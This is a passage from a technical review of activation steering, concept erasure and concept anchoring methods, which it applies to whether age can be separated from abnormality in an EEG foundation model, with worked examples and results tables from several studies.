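**h**′ = **h** + c‖**h**‖ **d**

Here ‖**h**‖ is the length of the activation **h**, also called its norm, and **d** is the concept direction scaled to length 1. If an activation has length 50, c = 0.2 adds a vector of length 10.

One can measure the strength of clamping in the same way, by dividing the length of the change by the length of the original activation. In the made-up encoder, clamping one feature moved the activation from (2, 1) to (1.1, −0.2), a change of 67% of the original length. Clamping two features moved it to (1.1, 0), a change of 60%. The fraction of features clamped, which the EEG study uses as its scale, therefore does not measure strength.

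Pushes equal to the same fraction of an activation's length still don't guarantee equal effects, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one number in every activation is about 100, while the others differ between inputs by about 1. A 10% push then has a length of about 10, ten times the natural differences. In a model without the large number, a 10% push would be far weaker relative to those differences.

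When Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength c from 0 to 8, the effect on the target rose, then fell as strong steering damaged the output. The best strength varied between models, so a researcher who tests only one strength can miss the effect by choosing a value that is too low or too high.

A poorly chosen intervention strength could cause both failures from the earlier worked example. An intervention that is too weak changes neither age nor disease, and one that is too strong removes both. An intermediate strength might remove age and spare disease.

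### Fixed and chosen settings

Researchers have to choose the layer and the strength together, and the combination is called the *operating point*. The audit by Wu and colleagues shows how much it can matter. They tested 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main analysis covers 24 concepts in five Qwen3 models. Each concept had a control, so that Paris, for example, was paired with Tokyo. To pass, a concept had to meet three conditions:

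- Steering toward Paris makes words related to Paris more likely, compared with words related to Tokyo.
- Steering toward Tokyo does the reverse.
- Steering in random directions does not produce the effect.

They first used a fixed operating point, two thirds of the way through the model with c = 1. They then tried 15 combinations of three layers and five strengths. They chose the best combination on three quarters of the concepts, scored it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until they had scored every concept. The table gives the share of concepts that passed:

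| Qwen3 model | Fixed setting | Setting chosen on held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At the fixed setting, most concepts in the largest of these models would seem unsteerable. At the chosen setting, three quarters were steerable.

Wu and colleagues warn that the two columns come from different procedures and aren't comparable point for point. The fixed rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they come from an initial set of eight concepts. If so, a rate of 0.25 means two concepts out of eight, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.59. Some of the improvement could therefore come from chance or the choice of concepts.

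The chosen settings may not be the best ones either. Every model did best with the layer at 80% of its depth, the deepest of the three tested. The researchers also chose a single setting for all the concepts in a model, although the effect of steering varied by kind of concept. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. The five concepts that failed in that model might have passed if the settings had been chosen separately for each concept.

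Scoring on held-out concepts corrects for the inflation that comes from picking the best of many noisy results. Even if no setting worked, the best of 15 independent results would average about 1.7 standard errors above zero. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of inflation when they selected single neurons that responded to a concept. The responses to texts with and without the concept were about six standard deviations apart on the data used for selection, but only about two apart on new data.

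Decoding was more stable than steering. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from all 17 models, with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68. Decoding involves fewer choices because there is no intervention whose strength must be set. So the EEG study's evidence that a strongly readable concept is encoded is probably more secure than its evidence that the concept can't be changed alone.

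### Readout

The verdict also depends on how researchers measure steerability. Steering had a larger average effect in Gemma-2-27B than in Mistral-Small-24B (22.9 versus 5.5), but a smaller share of concepts passed (54% versus 92%). Wu and colleagues prefer effect size because the pass rate depends heavily on which settings researchers try.

Automatic checks can also miss damage or misjudge whether the concept is present. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a setting at which a standard check for loops and very short answers detected no problems, although the variety of words had fallen to 35% of normal and no answer met their criteria for intact text. AxBench uses a language model to rate outputs, and Jørgensen and Hansen found cases in which the judge scored the concept zero although the text was clearly about it.

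For EEG networks, refitting the probes after clamping can change the verdict. Suppose an activation contains two copies of the disease signal, and the disease probe relies almost entirely on the cleaner one. If clamping the age features removes that copy, the fixed probe fails, which looks like entanglement. A refitted probe could still detect the disease from the other copy. But if the network's final layer also relies on the cleaner copy, the diagnosis will still get worse. Researchers therefore need to check the fixed probe, a refitted probe and the network's diagnosis.

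### Comparison

A concept can pass the three conditions in the audit by Wu and colleagues without being selectively steerable. Suppose steering toward Paris raises the log-probability of Paris words by 3, Tokyo words by 1 and London words by 3. The contrast between Paris and Tokyo is 2, which looks like a success, but the London words rise as much as the Paris words. Mueller and colleagues found similar side effects.

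The same applies to comparison interventions. Cao and colleagues argue that a single control intervention can't establish specificity, even when it changes the signal by the same amount as the intervention being tested. They compared alpha with only one other band, and a third might have had an even larger effect.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used stricter controls when they suppressed three features in Qwen together. Suppressing any one of them at the same strength left performance on ordinary tasks intact, but suppressing all three sometimes made the model write recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This kind of failure appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by about the same amount.

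They then suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size and overlap. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, so the failure was specific to the original three. But depending on the set, between 8% and 54% of the answers were damaged in other ways. Random directions also caused damage, reducing the variety of words by about a third.

### A protocol for calling a concept entangled

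These results suggest a stricter test than a single method at a single setting. For age in LaBraM, it could work as follows:

1. **Define success in advance.** For example, the AUROC for age has to fall below 0.6 while no off-target AUROC falls by more than 0.03.
2. **Try several directions and sets of features.** These should include probe weights, a difference of means from balanced data, and at least one edit that doesn't use the SAE. Features can be ranked by alignment, by how well they predict age, and by their influence on the diagnosis.
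3. **Sweep the layer and the strength.** Measure strength as a fraction of the activation's length. The range should run from no visible effect to general collapse, and if the best setting lies at the edge, extend the range.
4. **Choose the setting on one group of people and score it on another.** The EEG study has too few concepts to hold some out, but it can hold out people. Three directions, 12 layers and 10 strengths already give 360 settings to choose from.
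5. **Measure many off-target concepts.** Report each one separately, including the worst, along with the network's own diagnosis.
6. **Use matched controls.** Compare the result with random edits that move the activations equally far, and with edits aimed at unrelated concepts.
7. **Calculate confidence intervals by resampling people.** Repeat the test with newly trained SAEs and probes to see how much the result varies.

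Resampling can't make up for having too few test subjects. Cao and colleagues had only 2, 4 and 15 in their three datasets, and they warn that their interval describes those subjects rather than new ones.

A negative verdict also requires a narrow enough interval. Suppose an excess selectivity of at least 0.10 would be useful to a doctor. An estimate of 0.02 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07 rules out a useful effect for that method. The same estimate with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14 does not, because the interval includes values above 0.10.

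The possible outcomes then lead to different claims:

| Result on new people | Claim |
|---|---|
| Some setting removes age and spares the off-target concepts | Age is selectively steerable with respect to those concepts |
| Settings remove age, but all of them damage abnormality | Age is entangled with abnormality under the tested methods |
| No setting removes age | Age is not steerable by the tested methods, and entanglement remains unknown |
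| The intervals include both useful and useless effects | Undecided |

Planting an artificial concept, as in the test for non-encoded concepts, would strengthen the second and third claims. For these claims, the planted concept has to be separable. If the search finds no setting that works for it, the failure on age means little.

### What a negative result would leave open

The protocol covers edits to one layer at a time, mostly along fixed directions. Even if all of these failed to separate age from abnormality, an edit that adapts to each patient, changes several layers together or retrains the network might still succeed.

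The result also wouldn't identify the cause of the failure or show that the network uses age for its diagnosis.

Finally, the verdict would apply only to one trained network and one population. A LaBraM trained from a different random start might arrange the same concepts differently. Using a dataset with more healthy old people and more sick young ones, researchers might find a direction that they didn't find using the BrainCapture recordings.

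## Ways to make an entangled concept separable

If age is entangled with abnormality in LaBraM, researchers can look for a better way to edit the existing network or train a new one that keeps the two concepts apart. Editing takes less work, but it is constrained by what the network has already learned. Training a new network can prevent the overlap if researchers know in advance which concepts will matter.

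### Sparse instead of dense codes

One reason to steer SAE features rather than raw activations is to avoid the side effects of overlapping directions. If each input uses only a few features, a change to one concept should touch few of the features that carry the others. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, tested whether sparsity itself makes this difference. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in how they penalized the feature strengths zᵢ:

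sparse (L1) penalty = λ Σ |zᵢ|

dense (L2) penalty = λ Σ zᵢ²

The L1 penalty pulls small strengths toward zero as hard as large ones, so it drives many strengths to exactly zero. The L2 penalty pulls less as a strength shrinks, so it tends to leave many small strengths in place.

*Three Regimes of Concept Encoding in Neural Models* steered three small language models toward short, safe or long paths through a grid with walls. It averaged the codes of example paths to get a prototype for each type, then moved a new code step by step until that code was close to the target prototype compared with the other two. *Non-target drift* is how much the code's distance to those other two prototypes changed along the way.

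Both kinds of autoencoder reached the target about equally well, but the dense kind had more non-target drift. The largest ratio in 18 comparisons was 4.9, under the stronger of two penalties. Some of the drift is legitimate, because a code that moves toward "long" should move away from "short".

The models' behavior improved much less. With the weaker penalty, steering sparse codes in the Qwen model produced a correct safe path 15.2% of the time, compared with 14.8% for steering the raw activations. Invalid paths fell from 23.5% to 20.1%. The method requires training a separate autoencoder for each of the layer's attention heads, the units that look up information from earlier in the text. The model also has to write an answer before the optimization can start.

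Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee selective steering, since the very sparse SSAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested still had many side effects.

### Neurons for chosen concepts

A sparse code is little help if it has no feature for the concept. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* examined an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its features covered 96% of 1,197 basic visual concepts but only 55% of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet.

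The paper's solution gives each missing concept a neuron of its own, so nobody has to assemble the concept from scattered features. It works in three steps:

1. Score every SAE feature for how clearly it matches a concept and how well it steers the model, and delete the worst. This left about 30,000 features.
2. Add one neuron for each requested concept that the remaining features don't cover.
3. Train only the new neurons. They have to restore what the deletion lost, and their activity has to match the scores that CLIP, a model of images and text, gives each concept. The same concepts also have to be readable from the rebuilt activation.

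To test steering, the researchers showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They strongly activated one neuron, asked for a one-word description, and measured how close the word was in meaning to the neuron's concept:

| Neurons | Match with a concept | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
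| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept neurons | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The whole improvement in average steering comes from deleting poor features. The kept features score 0.252 on their own, and the new neurons lower the average slightly. The researchers chose which features to keep partly by how well they steered, so a high score is expected. But the new neurons can steer toward concepts that had no feature before.

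This test provides little evidence about entanglement because it doesn't measure side effects. The training doesn't penalize a neuron for changing other concepts when someone turns it up. According to the paper, AlignSAE, a similar method for language models, adds a penalty meant to keep the chosen concepts separate from the other features.

Training took 110,000 steps on one high-end GPU. It needed no human labels, because CLIP supplied the scores. An EEG version would probably have to use clinical labels, and if older patients were more often ill, the age neuron would partly encode illness.

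### Nonlinear erasure and exact steering

LEACE removes only the information about a concept that a linear probe can detect. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) aims to remove everything about the concept that any probe could detect, and to let the user put the concept back with a different value. It suits concepts that overlap in ways no single direction can describe.

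They train an encoder e that turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder d that rebuilds x from z and the concept's label c:

loss = ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ × dependence between z and c

With suitable settings, the dependence measure HSIC is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder receives the patient's age group as a label, so the code doesn't have to contain it, and the second term penalizes the code if it does. To steer an adult's activation toward childhood, one encodes it and then decodes the result with the label "child".

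Simai and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly. Their theorem assumes that the concept c and everything else, u, fully determine the activation, so x = f(u, c). Different pairs of u and c must give different activations, and u must be independent of c. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, then, with one further condition,

d(e(f(u, c)), c′) = f(u, c′)

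In words, the decoder returns exactly the activation that the same u would have had with the new concept value c′.

Suppose that u is just health, and that 70% of people are healthy and 30% ill at every age. Healthy and ill adults need different codes, because the decoder gets the label "adult" for both and would otherwise confuse them. The same is true of children. Independence requires each code to be equally common among adults and children, so the 70% of adults who are healthy must share a code with the 70% of children who are healthy. Changing only the label therefore turns a healthy adult into a healthy child.

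The further condition rules out symmetry. If half the people were ill at every age, the encoder could swap the codes for ill and healthy among children. Reconstruction would still be perfect and the codes would still be independent of age, but changing the age label would turn a healthy adult into an ill child. Balancing a dataset can create this symmetry.

Real data seldom meet these conditions. Age and illness are correlated, so u contains information about c, and no code can keep all of u while removing that information. A label such as "child" also leaves out the exact age. The exact age then belongs to u and reveals the label. Reconstruction is never perfect, and a finite sample can't prove independence.

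Simai and colleagues tested the first problem in a simulation where u was three random numbers and they controlled how strongly the concept depended on the first number. A probe for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The second and third numbers remained almost fully readable, but the first became less readable as the dependence grew. The steering error rose from 0.011 with no dependence to 0.206 with complete dependence, compared with about 1.5 when the activation was left unchanged.

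A probe for the target concept scored every steered activation as a success, even as the error grew almost twentyfold. The EEG study's target probe could miss the same kind of error. The simulation also violated the theorem's symmetry condition, because its random numbers followed a symmetrical bell curve. Steering may have worked anyway because the simulated activations contained u directly, which made it easy to learn one code for all concept values.

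On real text, the researchers removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. A nonlinear probe then predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, where always guessing "male" would give 54%. A probe for profession still reached about 74%, compared with 61% for the best earlier method at a similar level of erasure. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best of five training runs for each method.

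Steering a language model as it wrote was harder. When they replaced Qwen2.5-7B's final activations at every word, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the original model finds the text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage, so the problem was reconstruction error. They therefore kept the original activation **h** and added only the difference between two decodings:

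**h**′ = **h** + β [d(e(**h**), c′) − d(e(**h**), c)]

Errors that the two decodings share cancel out. With β = 1, the average toxicity of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity was only 3.8. A simpler method that matches averages and covariances did almost as well, with 0.078 and 3.9. The new formula no longer guarantees erasure, because the original activation remains in the sum.

A prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity with 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that removed all information about toxicity would therefore have to remove some information about the topic.

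The method takes only about nine minutes to train on the biographies with one GPU, but it needs a concept label for every training example.

### Reserving a place during training

Sparse Concept Anchoring assigns a concept a direction before training begins. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, designed it to prevent overlapping directions and concepts spread over many features. They tested it on tiny autoencoders that compress a color's red, green and blue values into a vector of four or five numbers, scale that vector to length 1, and rebuild the color. They reserved the first number for the target concept, red, so its direction **v** was (1, 0, 0, 0) in the four-number network.

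The training loss adds up several terms:

| Term | Formula | Applied to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | squared reconstruction error | All colors | Rebuild the color |
| Separation | average of (**z**ᵢ · **z**ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ | All pairs in a batch | Spread activations out |
| Anchor | 1 − **z** · **v** | Labelled examples | Pull the concept toward **v** |
| Subspace | sum of squares outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled examples | Confine a concept to several dimensions |
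| Anti-anchor | max(0, **z** · **v**) | All colors | Push activations away from a direction |
| Anti-subspace | sum of squares inside the reserved dimensions | All colors | Keep other concepts out |

Raising cosine similarity to the power of 100 makes the separation term affect only near-duplicates. A pair of activations with cosine similarity 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes 0.00003.

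The method needed few labels: on average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) were labelled "red". But the examples came from a grid of only 512 colors, so the network saw each color about 188 times, and pure red alone received its label about 15 times. The same percentage may therefore not be enough in other datasets, such as three labelled patients out of 3,000.

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the activation's reading along **v** while the network runs, if that reading is positive, and can be switched off again. *Weight ablation* permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first number. The table shows how much each one increased the reconstruction error, which was zero to two decimal places beforehand:

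| Color | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, gray, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error for red should be 0.25 if the network outputs medium gray instead, and about 0.33 if it outputs a random color, so both interventions removed red almost completely. Ablation also destroyed cyan in the *anchored* network, which used only the terms that attract labelled examples, because that network had put cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis. Suppression spared cyan because its reading on that axis was negative.

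Training for the *isolated* network added two repulsive terms, one to keep all colors out of the first dimension and one to push them away from −**v**. These terms dominated early in training and cleared the axis. The anchor then pulled red onto it, and ablation now left cyan intact.

These results come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a color's similarity to red predicted its error. R² averaged 0.95 with a spread of 0.02 for suppression, but 0.86 with a spread of 0.15 for ablation in the isolated design. Ablation, the permanent removal, therefore depended much more on the random starting point.

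The main drawback is that the concept must be chosen before the network is trained, so the method can't repair a LaBraM that is already trained. Fraser and Wielopolski also couldn't find fixed loss weights that worked, so they had to tune a schedule that changed the weights during training.

Nobody seems to have tested the method on anything larger. A follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, still lists transformers as the next step. One open question is whether a transformer could bypass the reserved place, for example by using attention to fetch the concept from other parts of the input.

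The color experiments also avoided correlated labels, because the grid contained every combination of red, green and blue. But if most of the labelled old patients in an EEG dataset were ill, the anchor would pull whatever they had in common, including illness, toward the direction reserved for age.

### A planted concept as a positive control

Sparse Concept Anchoring could also help test the three-regime diagnosis, although Fraser and Wielopolski don't propose this. The protocol for calling a concept entangled needs a planted concept known to be separable, and anchoring is a way to make one.

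Researchers could add a faint artificial rhythm to the EEGs of a random half of the patients and train an encoder that reserves one dimension for it. Because anchoring doesn't succeed in every run, they would first set that dimension to its average and confirm that the rhythm becomes unreadable while age and abnormality stay readable. They would then apply the EEG study's whole procedure, from the SAE to excess selectivity, without using their knowledge of the reserved dimension.

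Variations on this experiment would cover all three regimes:

| Planted concept | Verdict the EEG procedure should give |
|---|---|
| A rhythm with its own dimension | Selectively steerable |
| Two rhythms at opposite ends of one dimension | Encoded but entangled |
| A random label with no rhythm | Non-encoded |

The second case resembles that of red and cyan in the anchored network. The EEG study ranks features by the absolute value of their alignment, so it would probably clamp the features for both rhythms together. A one-sided edit such as suppression could still separate them, which would show that the method caused the entanglement.

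The first case would also help set the missing cutoff for "high" excess selectivity. A score of 0.03 for age would suggest real entanglement if separable planted concepts scored between 0.15 and 0.25, but would be weak evidence of it if they scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. However, a concept with its own dimension is an easy case, and a procedure that recognizes it as separable could still fail on a separable concept spread over many directions.

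### When two concepts always occur together

Suppose every old patient in a dataset is ill and every young patient is healthy. In the earlier model, an activation was A**a** + B**b** plus noise, where A stood for abnormality and B for old age. Here A and B are always equal, so the activation is A(**a** + **b**) plus noise. One can estimate **a** + **b** from these data, but not **a** and **b** separately, because adding any vector to **a** and subtracting it from **b** gives the same activations.

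None of the methods in this section can separate age from illness if every old patient in the data is ill and every young patient is healthy. A probe for age is also a probe for illness, because the labels are identical. A sparse autoencoder can use one feature for both concepts instead of two. Nonlinear erasure removes both, and its decoder was never trained on a healthy old patient, so nothing in training determines what it should produce for one. Anchoring age would anchor illness in the same place. Adding more patients of the same two kinds wouldn't help.

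A few exceptions make the problem solvable in principle, but the estimates are poor. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are old, and that all but five of the old patients are ill and all but five of the young ones are healthy. Estimating **a** separately from **b** requires comparing ill and healthy patients of the same age, so each comparison depends on a group of five. The resulting direction is about five times as noisy as it would be with 250 patients in each of the four groups. Matching the precision of the balanced groups with the same proportions would take about 25 times as many patients.

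The more efficient solution is to look for healthy old people and ill young people, but such exceptions don't exist when two concepts are linked by definition. Doctors count epileptiform discharges as abnormal, so no normal recording contains them, and no steering method can make a recording normal while leaving its discharges in place.
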